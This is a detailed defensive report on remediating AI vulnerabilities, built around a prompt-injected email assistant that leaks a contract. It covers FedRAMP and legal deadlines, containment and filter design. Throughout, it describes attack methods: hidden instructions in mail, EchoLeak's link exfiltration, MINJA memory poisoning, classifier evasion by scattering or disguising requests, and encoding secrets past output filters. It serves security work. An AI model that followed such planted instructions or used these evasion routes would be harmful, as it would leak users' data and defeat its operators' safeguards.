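| Rating | Expected effect of exploitation |
| --- | --- |
| N0 | Adverse effects extremely unlikely |
| N1 | Minimal effects on one or more agencies |
| N2 | Narrow effects on one or more agencies |
| N3 | Disruptive effect on one agency |
| N4 | Debilitating effect on one agency, or disruptive effect on several |
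| N5 | Debilitating effect on several agencies |

This scale factors in the number of affected customers and Microsoft's severity classes do not, so a Critical rating from Microsoft has no fixed equivalent. The same flaw could be N3 in an assistant that one agency uses and N4 in one that ten agencies use.

FedRAMP then gives a window for lowering the rating. Each cell below shows the window for Class C, then Class D.

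| Rating | Likely exploitable, internet-reachable | Likely exploitable, not internet-reachable | Not likely exploitable |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| N5 | 2 days / 12 hours | 4 days / 1 day | 16 days / 8 days |
| N4 | 4 days / 2 days | 8 days / 8 days | 64 days / 32 days |
| N3 | 16 days / 8 days | 32 days / 16 days | 128 days / 64 days |
| N2 | 48 days / 24 days | 128 days / 96 days | 192 days / 192 days |

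Below N2 there is no fixed window, and providers deal with what remains during routine operations, as they judge necessary.

Under FedRAMP's rules, providers "should" meet these windows, but they are not required to. They must, however, evaluate and report their vulnerabilities. They must also label a vulnerability as accepted if they have not fully mitigated or remediated it within 192 days of evaluation, or if they already know that they won't. In a public notice about CISA's directive, FedRAMP (2026) describes the windows as maximums and urges providers to act much faster.

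The same notice moved the date the rules become mandatory from 1 June 2027 to 7 December 2026. The earlier plan included a grace period until January 2028. Under the new schedule, a service that does not yet comply can keep its certification under a corrective action plan until 7 March 2027, after which FedRAMP intends to revoke it. Edits to the rules in October 2026 did not change these dates. The main change was the addition of N0, which makes clear that a provider can reduce the expected impact to almost nothing.

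### Deadlines for the email assistant

Suppose the email assistant's vendor holds a Class C certification and sells to several agencies. The vulnerability is likely exploitable because the attack worked in testing, and it is internet-reachable because the attack arrives by email. Losing contracts would be disruptive for more than one customer, so the rating is N4. The vendor has four days from evaluation to lower the rating. It would have 16 days at N3 and 48 days at N2.

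The rules leave open whether those later windows run from the original evaluation or start again each time the rating falls. FedRAMP measures them "from evaluation" and takes account of the current rating, which suggests that each re-evaluation starts a new window. But its reporting rules ask for a single time of completed evaluation and then, separately, the time of each later reduction, which fits a single start better. The difference adds up to 20 days in this example:

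| Change to the assistant | What the attacker can still do | New rating | Due, counting from the first evaluation | Latest date if each window restarts |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| An employee must approve every outgoing message | Steal a document if the employee approves | N3 | Day 4 | Day 4 |
| No sending in sessions that read outside mail, and no other way out for data | Distort a summary | N2 | Day 16 | Day 20 |
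| Strip hidden text and warn about payment details that come from outside mail | Occasionally distort a summary, with little effect | N1 | Day 48 | Day 68 |

The new ratings are judgements, and the vendor would have to test each change to justify them. The N3 rating, for example, assumes that employees reject most malicious messages, making an attack unlikely to disrupt more than one customer. If testing showed that employees approved nearly everything, the finding would still be N4 and the vendor would have missed its first deadline.

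Counting from the first evaluation is the safer choice because it meets the deadlines on either reading. It also keeps a vendor from gaining extra time by splitting one repair into many small reductions. More simply, a vendor that can do without the sending feature can switch it off and close the other routes for data on the first day, which takes the rating straight from N4 to N2. It can then use the rest of the 48 days to build a version that is safe to turn back on.

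None of this repairs the model. If the vendor knows that its model provider has no lasting fix and that the remaining risk is more than negligible, it can immediately label the weakness as accepted instead of waiting 192 days. Doing so starts the formal risk acceptance process while the other repairs go ahead.

The email assistant remains internet-reachable even with a prompt-injection filter in place, though one of FedRAMP's rules could easily mislead a team into thinking otherwise. Under that rule, a vulnerability stops being internet-reachable once the provider intercepts or filters the input that triggers it. This makes sense for a software bug if a filter can recognise every input that triggers it, but a prompt-injection filter can't recognise every injection. Applying the rule to the email assistant would double the first window from four days to eight and extend the 48-day window to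 128. The vendor may still be able to argue for a lower impact rating, but it would need test results to support that.

A customer needs its own deadlines even when its vendor has set some. According to IANS Research, CISA's directive makes each agency responsible for meeting the deadlines even when a cloud provider hosts the system. A private company is in a similar position in practice, since its contracts are at risk whether or not its vendor is on schedule. It needs a deadline for a step it can take without the vendor, such as disabling the assistant on sensitive mailboxes by the end of the first day.

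### Legal reporting deadlines

A repair deadline limits how long a weakness can go on causing harm, while a reporting deadline limits how long an organisation can wait before telling an authority about it. Reporting deadlines usually start when the organisation becomes aware of an event, not when it finishes an evaluation, and the organisation can meet them with an incomplete report. A vendor could therefore fix a flaw within hours and still break the law by not reporting it, or report it on time and take months to fix it.

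The main deadlines in EU and Californian rules that bear on AI are:

| Rule | Who reports | What they report | First report due |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| EU AI Act, high-risk systems | Provider of the system | Serious incident | 15 days after becoming aware; 10 days for a death; 2 days for a widespread infringement or a serious, irreversible disruption of critical infrastructure |
| EU AI Act, general-purpose models with systemic risk | Provider of the model | Serious incident | Without undue delay |
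| EU code of practice for general-purpose AI | Signatories that provide models with systemic risk | Serious incident | 2 days for critical infrastructure; 5 days for a serious cybersecurity breach; 10 days for a death; 15 days for other serious harm |
| EU Cyber Resilience Act | Manufacturer of a digital product | Actively exploited vulnerability, or severe security incident | Early warning in 24 hours; fuller notification in 72 hours |
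| California's Transparency in Frontier Artificial Intelligence Act | Developer of a frontier model | Critical safety incident | 15 days after discovery; 24 hours if there is an imminent risk of death or serious injury |

Not all of these apply yet. The EU has postponed the main duties for high-risk systems to December 2027 or August 2028, depending on the type of system, so the deadlines in the first row will probably matter little before then. The duties for general-purpose models have applied since August 2025. The code of practice is voluntary, but it sets specific time limits where the Act requires only action "without undue delay". The Cyber Resilience Act's reporting duties began on 11 September 2026, and California's law took effect on 1 January 2026.

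Most findings about AI systems would not trigger any of these duties. The AI Act's definition of a serious incident requires certain kinds of actual harm, such as a death, serious damage to property or a breach of laws that protect fundamental rights. California's law is narrower and covers events such as a loss of control over a frontier model that injures someone. A researcher's demonstration that the email assistant can leak a dummy contract meets neither definition.

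If a criminal steals a real contract, the vendor may have to send an early warning within 24 hours under the Cyber Resilience Act. This duty applies only if the vendor's assistant counts as a product under that law, which is not certain for a service that runs entirely online. If the contract contains personal data, the customer may have to notify a data protection authority within 72 hours under the EU's General Data Protection Regulation, which applies whether or not AI was involved. Both deadlines could pass before the four-day repair window ends, so someone should check the reporting duties as soon as there is evidence of a real attack.

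Under the Cyber Resilience Act, a manufacturer's final report on an exploited vulnerability is due 14 days after a corrective or mitigating measure becomes available. The Act does not set a number of days for the repair itself. From December 2027, it will require manufacturers to remediate vulnerabilities "without delay" and leave them to justify how long that takes.

Certification schemes can add their own reporting duties. FedRAMP says Class C and Class D providers should treat an internet-reachable, likely exploitable vulnerability rated N4 or N5 as a reportable incident until they have reduced it to N3. Under that rule, the email assistant's vendor would report the flaw even if nobody had exploited it.

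### The dispute over fixed deadlines

The main argument for fixed deadlines is accountability. If a plan gives a finding four days and names an owner, anyone can see on day five whether the owner was late. Nick Andersen, CISA's acting director, similarly defended the directive in a statement to CyberScoop, saying that clear timelines and criteria improve transparency and help agencies plan their resources. A shared deadline also makes organisations comparable. A buyer can ask two vendors what share of their N4 findings they reduced within four days, but the answers mean little if each vendor has promised only to act "promptly".

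It's much less clear that deadlines speed up repairs. SecurityWeek's *CISA Directs Federal Agencies to Prioritize Security Patches Based on Risk* notes that BOD 22-01 did not penalise agencies that missed its deadlines. Across organisations generally, the share of KEVs fully remediated fell from 38% one year to 26% the next, according to Verizon figures cited by Tenable. This is weak evidence against deadlines, because many of the organisations in Verizon's data were not federal agencies and so were not bound by the directive. It suggests that publishing a deadline achieves little if nobody enforces it.

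Critics also worry about rushed repairs. IANS Research calls CISA's windows unusually aggressive and shorter than those of most mature companies. Carpenter, who supports the directive's approach, expects large organisations to struggle with a three-day deadline, particularly where a board has to approve each change. Those boards exist partly because hasty changes break things. In an AI system the damage may be hard to spot. A system prompt rewritten overnight to stop one attack could make the assistant refuse legitimate requests or leave it vulnerable to a different attack.

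Cosmetic repairs are probably a greater danger for AI findings. A developer with one day left can add a filter for the exact sentence in the report, rerun the test, and record a success. A tight deadline can also tempt a provider to change the rating. Under FedRAMP's matrix, a Class C provider that reclassifies an internet-reachable N4 finding from likely to not likely exploitable gets 64 days instead of four. If an attack works only some of the time, a few failed replays could seem to justify the change. FedRAMP warns that reckless or deliberate misjudgements of exploitability will count against a provider's certification, but that threat works only if someone checks the evidence. A plan can reduce the temptation by requiring someone other than the repair's owner to approve any change that extends a deadline.

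The strongest objection to short deadlines for AI vulnerabilities is that some repairs cannot meet them. An application builder can't retrain a model it rents, and the model provider may not know how to remove the weakness. If the plan still requires remediation in 14 days, the builder can miss the deadline, withdraw the product or describe a mitigation as a repair. Too many impossible deadlines would also make people more likely to ignore the achievable ones.

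FedRAMP's approach largely avoids this problem because it sets deadlines for reducing harm, which the builder can usually do by removing a tool or restricting access. A fixed number of days seems right for those steps. For a change to the model, the builder could more honestly commit to a date by which the model provider must say whether it plans a repair, and then to regular dates for retesting. The builder can meet those dates even if the weakness is permanent, and a missed date would still show that someone had stopped working on it.

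## The immediate window: limiting harm in the first hours and days

In the first hours and days, a team tries to prevent further harm and find out whether anyone has already used the attack. Very little of this work repairs the weakness itself. A vendor can switch off a risky feature on the first day only if the switch exists and someone has the authority to use it. Most of the published guidance comes from incident response, which assumes that an attack has taken place. The same steps suit a weakness found in testing, because the team doesn't yet know whether somebody else found it earlier.

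### The first actions, in order

The team begins by naming one person who can take the system offline. In CoSAI's incident framework, the incident commander is accountable for that decision, an AI engineer carries it out, and the legal team advises. OWASP's *GenAI Incident Response Guide* (2025) instead assigns a model governance lead, who also checks the model's versions and documentation, to decide on a rollback or a kill switch (a control that shuts a system down at once). CoSAI's assignment is probably safer at night, since an incident commander is more likely to be on call. In a small company, one person may hold both roles. A customer also needs its own decision-maker, who can act before the vendor replies.

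Preserving evidence comes next. CoSAI recommends making forensic copies before containing anything. Hasty action can destroy volatile data, such as the contents of a computer's memory, and can alert the attacker, according to TechTarget's report on an older CISA warning about ordinary computer systems. For AI applications, it helps to check whether an action would erase evidence. Turning off a tool leaves the logs intact, so a team facing active harm can do it immediately. Resetting an assistant's memory or deleting a poisoned document destroys evidence, so the team has to make a copy first.

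The team then closes the harmful path with the narrowest change that works reliably. If nobody knows which path the attack used, the whole application should go offline until someone does.

Exposed passwords, keys and access tokens keep working after the original hole is closed, so the team has to revoke them too. CoSAI illustrates this with the 2019 Capital One breach, which didn't involve an AI system. The attacker used a badly configured firewall to obtain temporary credentials, then reached more than 700 storage buckets and took data on over 106 million people. In CoSAI's playbook for this kind of attack, responders isolate the affected machine and disable its keys in the same step. In an AI application, the team has to consider both the credentials the tools use and any that appeared in text the model could read.

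Next, the team checks whether anyone has already exploited the flaw. CISA (2026) requires this forensic triage for some flaws, and *Patching Is Not Remediation. CISA Just Made That Federal Policy*, a post by the security vendor Elastio, quotes the agency's reason: "Applying a patch generally does not evict a threat actor." An attacker who has manipulated an AI agent may have put a false record in its memory, added a document to its search index or given an outsider access to a shared file, and turning off the email tool does not undo these changes.

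Finally, the organisation tells the people affected what happened, what it has switched off and what they should do. CoSAI makes the legal team accountable for external messages and has communications staff write them. OWASP suggests updating stakeholders hourly during a critical incident and daily during a high-severity one. It also suggests a backup channel outside the organisation's systems, in case an attacker is reading its mail. This step comes last because it depends on the others, but the organisation may have to send an incomplete notice much earlier to meet a legal reporting deadline.

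### Evidence from an AI system

Web server logs and database logs still matter, but they rarely explain why a model took an action. For that, the team needs a record of everything the model received and produced:

- **Prompts:** the user's input and the system prompt as they stood at the time, with the sampling settings.
- **Raw outputs:** the model's exact text, before the application formatted or filtered it.
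- **Model name and version.**
- **Retrieved documents:** the passages that the application actually put into the model's input. The source file may have changed since.
- **Tool calls:** each function, its arguments, its result and the account it ran under.
- **Memory state:** a snapshot of stored records, and of the search index if the system has one.

Timestamps and a session identifier link the records of an incident. Without that link, an investigator may have a suspicious email and an outgoing message but no way to show that one led to the other.

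Raw outputs matter because a replay may not reproduce them. Even if the model produces a harmless summary on replay, its original output may have been harmful, and only the original record can show what it produced.

A screenshot or cleaned-up transcript is a poor substitute for the raw text. According to OWASP, EchoLeak, a flaw in Microsoft 365 Copilot, involved links whose addresses were built to carry stolen data and whose markup evaded Copilot's link removal. The displayed page could show an ordinary link, while the raw text would contain the full address and any data it carried.

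OWASP advises securing a snapshot of any model that keeps learning while in use, because its behaviour can change during the investigation. An organisation that rents its model usually can't copy the weights, but it can save the version identifier and ask the provider to preserve its own logs.

Prompts often contain personal or confidential material, as OWASP points out, and logging them creates another copy of that material. CoSAI recommends deciding during system design which logs to keep, because storage is limited and nobody can recover a log that was never written. After responding to an incident at an agency that had not tested its response plan, CISA recommended keeping detailed logs in a central location, separate from the systems being logged. That advice was for ordinary networks, but it applies at least as well to an agent that can edit files.

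CoSAI warns that user inputs may later become training data, so the team should find out whether the malicious text has entered a training set. It also warns that an AI tool used in the investigation can be attacked. If an analyst pastes the attacker's email into an assistant and asks for an explanation, the hidden instruction could run again. CoSAI suggests isolated environments for this work, and the assistant inside one should have no tools that can send anything out.

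### Containment by type of system

The containment measures in this table come from CoSAI, which groups them by system design, but the drawbacks and reversal steps follow from how each measure works.

| System | Measure | What it stops | Cost to users | How to reverse it |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Basic chatbot | Emergency filters on inputs and outputs | Wordings and answers that the filter recognises | Some legitimate requests fail | Remove the added rules |
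| Basic chatbot | Lower temperature | Some attacks that rely on an unlikely answer | More repetitive replies | Restore the recorded setting |
| Chatbot with memory | Reset memory or purge history | Planted records reaching later conversations | Lost preferences and past work | Restore only the records that pass review |
| Chatbot with memory | Isolate sessions | One conversation affecting another | No continuity between conversations | Reconnect sessions after checking stored records |
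| Retrieval system | Quarantine a document or source | Planted text reaching the model | Missing or less complete answers | Clean the source and rebuild its index entries |
| Retrieval system | Check retrieved passages more strictly | Passages that fail the check | Fewer sources and slower answers | Return to the earlier threshold |
| Agent | Disable a tool | Every action through that tool | Users do the task by hand | Turn the tool back on after a repair |
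| Agent | Narrow permissions or require extra authorisation | Actions beyond the permitted scope | More interruptions and failed tasks | Restore permissions one at a time |

A basic chatbot is the hardest to contain without shutting it down, because it has nothing to disconnect. Filters miss reworded attacks, and lowering the temperature can make an attack more likely to succeed. Temperature is the sampling setting that controls how often a model picks less likely words. In a simplified case where the model's choice between two words decides whether it complies with an attack, halving the temperature squares the odds between them. An attack that worked 30% of the time would then work about 16% of the time, but one that worked 70% of the time would work about 84%. The team should therefore measure the attack success rate at the new setting before relying on it.

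Poisoned agent memory needs a slower approach than a full reset. CoSAI describes MINJA, a research attack in which someone with only ordinary user access leads an agent to store false reasoning. In a medical example, the agent stored false reasoning about one patient and retrieved it when another user later asked about that patient. Wiping the whole memory would destroy the evidence and every user's legitimate records, while restoring a full backup could bring the malicious records back. Under CoSAI's playbook, responders instead suspend access to the suspect part of the memory, send a snapshot to analysts, and then delete or relabel the malicious records. Users lose some continuity in the meantime but keep most of their data.

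Retrieval systems can also keep copies of deleted material. Many divide each document into passages and store a numerical representation of each one in a search index. If someone deletes the original file, its passages may stay in the index and continue to reach the model. CoSAI's playbook for poisoned retrieval calls for removing the item from the index, having people review it, and then rebuilding the entries. The application should also tell users that a source is missing, because the model may otherwise fill the gap with a plausible guess.

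Disabling an agent's tool is usually the strongest of these measures, provided the team blocks it in the code or account that carries out the call. If the team only tells the model in the system prompt not to use the tool, a model that an attacker has manipulated can still call it. The team should also check for queued actions, because turning the tool back on could send a malicious message the agent had already scheduled.

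For agents that also retrieve documents, CoSAI recommends combining the measures and focusing on the connections between components. For any type of system, it also lists rate limits and blocks on users or internet addresses. These work best against an attacker who needs many attempts. OWASP gives the example of an automatic rule that suspends an access key after more than 50 failed content checks from one address in ten minutes, which an injection arriving in a single email would not trigger.

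### Rolling back to an earlier version

A rollback replaces the current model, system prompt or configuration with an earlier one. It is most useful when a recent change introduced the weakness. For example, if last night's prompt edit removed a restriction, restoring the old prompt may solve the problem within minutes. A rollback doesn't fix a weakness that every version of the model shares, such as following hidden instructions. The quickest way to find out whether a rollback will work is to run the attack against the old version in a test environment.

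Rollback depends on preparation. CoSAI recommends keeping versions of system prompts and configurations, making secure backups of models and embeddings (the numerical representations in a search index), and regularly testing that they can be restored. The versions also have to be compatible. An old prompt may refer to a tool that no longer exists, and an index built with one embedding model generally won't work with another. If a company rents its model, the provider may have retired the earlier version, so the company should know the retirement date before its plan relies on a rollback.

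Rolling back to an older version also brings back its faults. The provider may have trained the newer model to resist attacks that still work on the older one, and an old configuration may restore excessive permissions or an outdated library. Owiredu-Ashley's results suggest that a company that rolls back from a newer model to GPT-4o mini, perhaps to fix a formatting error, could make itself far easier to attack.

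Before rolling back to an older version, the team should run the tests from its closed findings against that version. If there isn't time to run them all, it can start with the tests for the most severe findings and keep risky tools disabled until the rest are complete. The current finding stays open after a rollback, and the team should record which newer protections the organisation has given up.

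### CISA's timetable and OWASP's targets

According to Inside Privacy's summary, CISA's implementation guidance for its directive on security updates sets a 72-hour timetable for forensic triage. The guidance covers ordinary software at federal agencies, and the 72 hours start when CISA adds a flaw to its list of known exploited vulnerabilities. A learned weakness is usually not on that list, so an AI team can start counting when it confirms the finding or sees credible evidence of an attack, whichever comes first.

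| Hours | CISA's step | How it applies to a model weakness |
| --- | --- | --- |
| 0–2 | Decide whether triage is necessary, activate the team, set the scope and open a separate communication channel | Carries over; the scope includes model versions, tools and data sources |
| 2–24 | Preserve and collect volatile data | Carries over; includes live sessions and agent memory |
| 2–24 | After collecting the evidence, apply critical patches | Applies only to flaws in the surrounding software |
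| 6–24 | Contain affected systems and document each action | Carries over, though containment can often start sooner |
| 24–48 | Look for unauthorised access, spread to other systems, lasting footholds and stolen data | Carries over; includes planted memories and documents |
| 48–72 | Report the timeline, findings, containment and next steps | Carries over; should include the attack success rate |

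Patching is the step least suited to AI vulnerabilities. *CISA Directive Highlights Risk Based Vulnerability Management*, an alert from the law firm Wiley, notes that the guidance doesn't address vulnerabilities that have no patch. Weaknesses that a model learns in training usually have no patch available, so an AI team has to rely on containment for longer and needs to choose measures that the business can tolerate for weeks.

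OWASP's guide is much more demanding about speed. Its example targets for a critical incident are:

- initial containment in under 15 minutes
- eradication in under four hours
- restored service in under eight hours.

The gap between OWASP's 15 minutes and CISA's six hours is smaller than it looks. OWASP counts from a declared incident that is already doing serious harm, whereas CISA's timetable starts with news that attackers are using a flaw somewhere, and the agency may find its own systems untouched. CISA also has to allow for an attacker inside the network who might react, which an attacker who can only send emails has much less opportunity to do.

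Fifteen minutes seems achievable if someone on call has the authority and a tested switch. The four-hour target for eradication is less realistic. OWASP defines eradication as removing the malicious component or addressing the root cause, for example by deploying a new, verified model. In four hours, a team can delete a poisoned document or replace a leaked key, but it can't retrain a model to resist prompt injection. An organisation that adopts the target should limit it to causes it can remove that quickly.

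OWASP is more useful on scope. It asks the team to trace the "blast radius" beyond the affected machines to other applications that use the model's output and decisions people have already made with it. For example, false bank details in a summary can still cause a fraudulent payment after the team takes the assistant offline.

### The first three days of the email assistant

Suppose an employee finds the supplier contract in the sent folder at 9 a.m. and reports it. By 9.15, the vendor's incident commander has an engineer withdraw the assistant's permission to send mail for all customers. The engineer also turns off outside calendar invitations and automatic image loading, because either could leak data. Staff can still read summaries and drafts but must send replies themselves. The vendor warns them not to rely on payment details in a summary.

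Meanwhile, the customer's security team exports the original message, including its headers and hidden text, to a restricted store, then removes every copy from mailboxes and the assistant's index. Forwarding the email to the security team can alter the hidden formatting and puts the attack in another mailbox that the assistant may read. Deleting the email without first exporting it would leave the vendor with nothing to test.

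During the first day, the vendor saves the session records and looks for other victims. Searching for the email's wording could miss some of them, since the attacker may have varied it. A better search covers every message the assistant sent to an outside address during a session in which it had read outside mail. The search should go back to the day the sending feature launched. If that was 90 days ago and the assistant's logs cover only the last 30, the mail server's records may fill the gap. If they don't, the vendor should report that 60 days remain unexamined.

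The assistant's own mail token probably doesn't need emergency replacement if it stayed on the vendor's server and the model never received it. But if the contract contains a login for the supplier's ordering portal, the customer and the supplier should revoke that login on the first day.

The customer tells the employee and the supplier what has leaked, and its legal team checks what it is required to report. The vendor warns its other customers, whose assistants had the same weakness, and sends the model provider a copy of the attack. Within 72 hours, the vendor should have a report that separates the confirmed theft from any suspected ones and lists every feature it has switched off.

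### When the immediate window ends

The team can move on before it understands the root cause, but it should first meet these conditions:

- The harmful path is closed, and so are the obvious alternatives. For a disabled tool, the tester should call the tool directly and confirm that the system refuses. This is more reliable than asking the model to try, since the model might simply decline.
- The evidence is in a safe place, with a record of who has handled it.
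- The relevant people have revoked every credential known to be exposed.
- The team has searched for earlier exploitation over a stated period and recorded any gaps.
- Affected people have had a first notice, and someone has decided which authorities to tell.
- Every containment measure has an owner, a review date and written steps for reversing it.
- The finding has an owner and a deadline for its next repair.

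If the first condition still fails after a week, the decision-maker should shut down more of the system or record why the organisation is accepting continued exposure, rather than extend the window. Once all the conditions hold, the assistant can keep running without its sending feature while developers work on the repair. CoSAI recommends bringing features back in phases, with leadership approval and closer monitoring than usual, so the engineer who switched off sending at 9.15 shouldn't be able to turn it back on alone.

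## Input and output filters as interim controls

With sending switched off, the email assistant can no longer leak contracts, but the vendor's customers have lost a feature they use every day. The vendor might try to restore it before a lasting repair is ready by adding a filter that screens incoming mail for hidden instructions. A filter checks what goes into a model or what comes out, and can block it, remove part of it or flag it for attention. Developers can often add one within a day or two without changing the model. How much protection it gives depends largely on whether the material it checks has a fixed format.

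### Fixed formats and free text

The prompt filters, input validation and output filtering that CoSAI recommends vary greatly in strength.

Strict input validation checks a value against a rule that it either passes or fails. The rule may concern the value's type (a date), its length (at most 20 characters), the allowed values (one of four currencies) or its source (a file from the company's own contract store). Suppose a delivery chatbot asks for an order number and the application accepts only eight digits. No attacker can then use that field to send the model an instruction, because eight digits can't contain one. The application's access controls still have to check that the order belongs to the person asking.

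An email has no fixed format to check. The vendor can cap its length, but a harmful instruction fits into a dozen words. The vendor can also let the assistant read mail only from known suppliers, which keeps out most strangers but doesn't test the text itself. An attacker who has taken over a supplier's account would still get through, as would a malicious message forwarded by an honest supplier.

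To judge the text itself, the vendor needs a classifier, usually a small language model that scores how likely a text is to be an attack. The vendor sets a threshold and blocks everything that scores above it. A lower threshold catches more attacks but also blocks more legitimate mail. A classifier's detection rate (the share of attacks it flags) therefore means little without its false positive rate (the share of legitimate requests it flags).

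A keyword rule also gives a definite result, but an attacker can evade it by rewording, and it can block too much. *PIDS-Bench* (2026), a benchmark for prompt-injection detectors, includes a simple matcher that almost never fired on ordinary text but still blocked harmless text about security. A similar rule could block an employee's request for a summary of a security newsletter.

### Checks on outputs

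Strict rules often work better on outputs than on inputs, because a model's action has to take a form that software can execute. For example, an email assistant has to fill in a recipient field to send a message, and the application can check that address against an approved list before the message is sent.

A list of approved recipients that includes anyone who has written in would allow the theft, since the attacker wrote the original email. The check also has to compare the whole address, because a rule that looks for "supplier.com" anywhere in it would accept "supplier.com.example.net". The check belongs in the code that sends the mail, and it has to cover copied recipients and calendar guests. If the vendor gets all this right, the assistant can't send mail to an address that isn't on the list, whatever the model has read, but it could still send the wrong document to an approved supplier.

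Links need a similar list of approved domains. The application should remove other links and external images before it displays a reply, and interpret the markup exactly as the browser will. Simple pattern matching is probably not enough, as EchoLeak showed. An approved site that redirects visitors elsewhere can also allow data to leak.

An output filter can detect many access keys by their standard prefix and length, and the application can search outgoing text for the passwords it holds. An attacker can defeat both checks by having the model encode the secret first. Confidential contracts are harder to detect because they have no standard pattern. Injection classifiers are not a reliable way to catch leaks either. In *Where Agent Defenses Fail* (2026), Prompt Guard 2, a small injection classifier from Meta, flagged none of five sample payloads, although four contained synthetic sensitive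 data.

### From a finding to a filter

The work of turning a finding into a filter has six steps. For the email assistant, they might look like this:

1. **Collect the attack.** The vendor takes the original message from the evidence store, with its hidden formatting intact, and adds any similar messages from the search for other victims.
2. **Generate variants.** A language model rewrites the attack with different wording, languages, hiding places and goals. The vendor sets some variants aside for testing and does not use them to build the filter.
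3. **Configure or train.** Developers write a strict rule for anything with a fixed format, such as the recipient. For the email text, they train a classifier or adjust an existing one.
4. **Test on legitimate traffic.** The sample should include difficult cases. Business mail is full of instructions meant for people, such as "please forward this to accounts", and a careless filter will flag them.
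5. **Deploy in logging mode.** The filter scores live mail and records what it would have blocked, but lets everything through. Sending has to stay off during this step, or the log may simply record the next theft.
6. **Start blocking.** The vendor begins with the action that costs users least. It can hide a flagged email from the assistant and leave it in the mailbox for the employee to read.

Some security products automate part of the third step. Palo Alto Networks' *Remediation Recommendations for AI Red Teaming Risk Assessment* describes a feature that matches each type of risk found in testing to a guardrail setting, which staff then apply by hand. This saves time, but a general setting for "prompt injection" may not stop the specific attack that testing found, so the team still needs the later steps.

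### Filters built from a few examples

Peng, Michael and colleagues (2024) gave an early statement of this approach in *Rapid Response*. Because no defence had stopped every jailbreak, they proposed that developers watch for new ones and quickly block the whole type. They tested this on six known jailbreak methods and three models. Each filter got as few as one successful example of each method, and a language model wrote up to 1,000 variants per method. They then tested the filters on new attacks of the same kinds and on altered versions, such as a request in a different code.

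A fine-tuned classifier did best of the five approaches. Given one example of each attack method, it cut attack success more than 240-fold for the original methods and more than 15-fold for the altered versions. Automatically written search patterns also worked well on the original methods but lost more of their effect on the altered ones. Much of the classifier's success came from training on the variants. The average attack success rate across both tests was 12% without them and about 1.3% with all 1,000 per method.

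These results probably overstate how well the filters would work in practice. Peng and colleagues chose the altered attacks in advance, whereas a real attacker can see an attempt fail and change it. The fine-tuned classifier barely increased refusals of harmless requests, but the harmless requests used to train and test it came from the same collection of conversations. Peng and colleagues acknowledge that this may explain part of the result.

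*Yesterday's Shield, Today's Spear* (Ming, Chen and colleagues, 2026) describes how Sangfor, a security company that employs some of the researchers, updates its commercial filter. Staff confirm a new type of failure and supply at least 30 examples. Language models then generate about 4,000 training texts, half of them harmless. For a new category of harmful content, the harmless texts cover the same subject as the harmful ones. A request for help with illegal gambling, for example, has a counterpart that discourages gambling, so the filter can't succeed by blocking the whole subject.

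An update takes 16 to 24 hours, including about two hours of human work, compared with 40 to 90 hours for the earlier manual process. Over two months, the system handled 14 of 15 new threats without staff taking over. Ming and colleagues call a threat "closed" when the updated filter is good enough to deploy, although the model behind it has not changed. The times seem to start when staff confirm a failure, so they exclude the time taken to notice it. Even so, the figures suggest that a prepared team could deploy a tailored filter well within the immediate window.

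### Anthropic's Constitutional Classifiers

Anthropic, the developer of the Claude models, has published unusually detailed tests of filters against jailbreaks. In *Constitutional Classifiers*, Sharma, Tong and colleagues (2025) trained one classifier to screen prompts and another to score answers as the model writes them, stopping an answer if its score gets too high. The training examples came from a "constitution", a written list of permitted and forbidden content. They mainly aimed to block universal jailbreaks, which are methods that work on most forbidden questions in a field such as chemical weapons.

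Human testers attacked a prototype for an estimated total of more than 3,000 hours. None of their 113 reports contained answers to all ten forbidden questions in even half the detail that an unrestricted model would give. But the prototype refused about 44% of traffic on Claude.ai, which made it unusable as a product.

A later, practical version covering chemical weapons cut jailbreak success from 86% to under 5% in automated tests. It raised refusals by 0.38 percentage points in a sample of 5,000 real conversations, or about 19 conversations. The evidence for this version was much weaker than for the prototype because no human testers had tried to break it. Sharma and colleagues set its thresholds by first capping the false positive rate on harmless conversations and then choosing the settings that caught the most attacks, a method other teams can use.

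The human trial also exposed an error in the surrounding software that let testers receive up to 128 more tokens after the output classifier had flagged an answer. A team should therefore test the deployed system as well as the classifier's scores, to confirm that a flag stops the text or tool call in time.

*Constitutional Classifiers++* (Cunningham, Wei and colleagues, 2026) found that attackers could evade the earlier design by scattering a request through harmless text or disguising the answer, for example by replacing chemical names with terms such as "food flavorings". A classifier that sees only the answer can easily miss such disguises, so the newer design reads the answer together with the question. The production version screens all traffic by checking the model's internal calculations, which takes very little compute, and sends about 5.5% of traffic to a larger classifier.

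In a month of logging on live traffic, this version flagged 0.05% of requests. Over an estimated 1,736 hours and 198,000 attempts, testers found one high-risk vulnerability and no universal jailbreak.

These results are good, but the improvement over the older design is less certain than it looks. Testers had found 13 high-risk vulnerabilities in the older design over 695,000 attempts. If the new version were no better, a trial of 198,000 attempts would still produce one or none about 12% of the time. Cunningham and colleagues also compare the 0.05% flag rate with the 0.38% from 2025, but their version of the older design refused only 0.073% of production traffic, so the new architecture seems to explain only a small part of that drop. An application builder that rents a model would also struggle to copy the design, since it usually can't read the model's internal calculations.

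External tests show that safeguards have improved but can still be broken. The UK AI Security Institute's *Frontier AI Trends Report* found a 40-fold difference in the effort needed to jailbreak models for certain kinds of request. According to the government's announcement, *Inaugural report pioneered by AI Security Institute gives clearest picture yet*, the time needed to find a universal jailbreak rose from minutes to several hours between model generations, but every system tested remained vulnerable. Protection can also be narrow. In *State of Jailbreaks*, a talk published by the research group FAR.AI, the speaker reports that testers needed about five hours to break one model on biological misuse and about ten minutes on other harmful topics.

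Expert testers outside Anthropic's paid programme found universal jailbreaks for an intermediate version of its classifiers, using substantial effort and automated tools. In February 2026, the AI Security Institute announced an automated technique that produces universal jailbreaks against the best-defended systems. In *The Attacker Moves Second*, Nasr, Carlini and colleagues (2025) bypassed 12 published defences by adapting their attacks to each one. Their success rates were above 90% for most of the defences, although most were originally reported to have rates near zero.

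### Independent tests of off-the-shelf detectors

The email assistant's vendor is more likely to download a detector than to train one on Anthropic's scale. In *Passing the Test You Trained On*, Liu (2026) tested fifteen detectors on material that an AI agent would read. Two of the test sets came from AgentDojo and τ-bench, which simulates customer service for a retailer and an airline. Liu replayed the correct tool calls for each task to collect harmless outputs, then planted attacks in the same kind of data. The third set, BIPIA, hides attacks in emails, tables and answers to coding questions.

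The table shows five of the detectors. The first two columns use each detector's default threshold. The other three show how many attacks each detector caught when Liu set its threshold to flag 1% of harmless items.

| Detector | Harmless AgentDojo outputs flagged | AgentDojo tasks stopped | AgentDojo attacks caught | τ-bench attacks caught | BIPIA attacks caught |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
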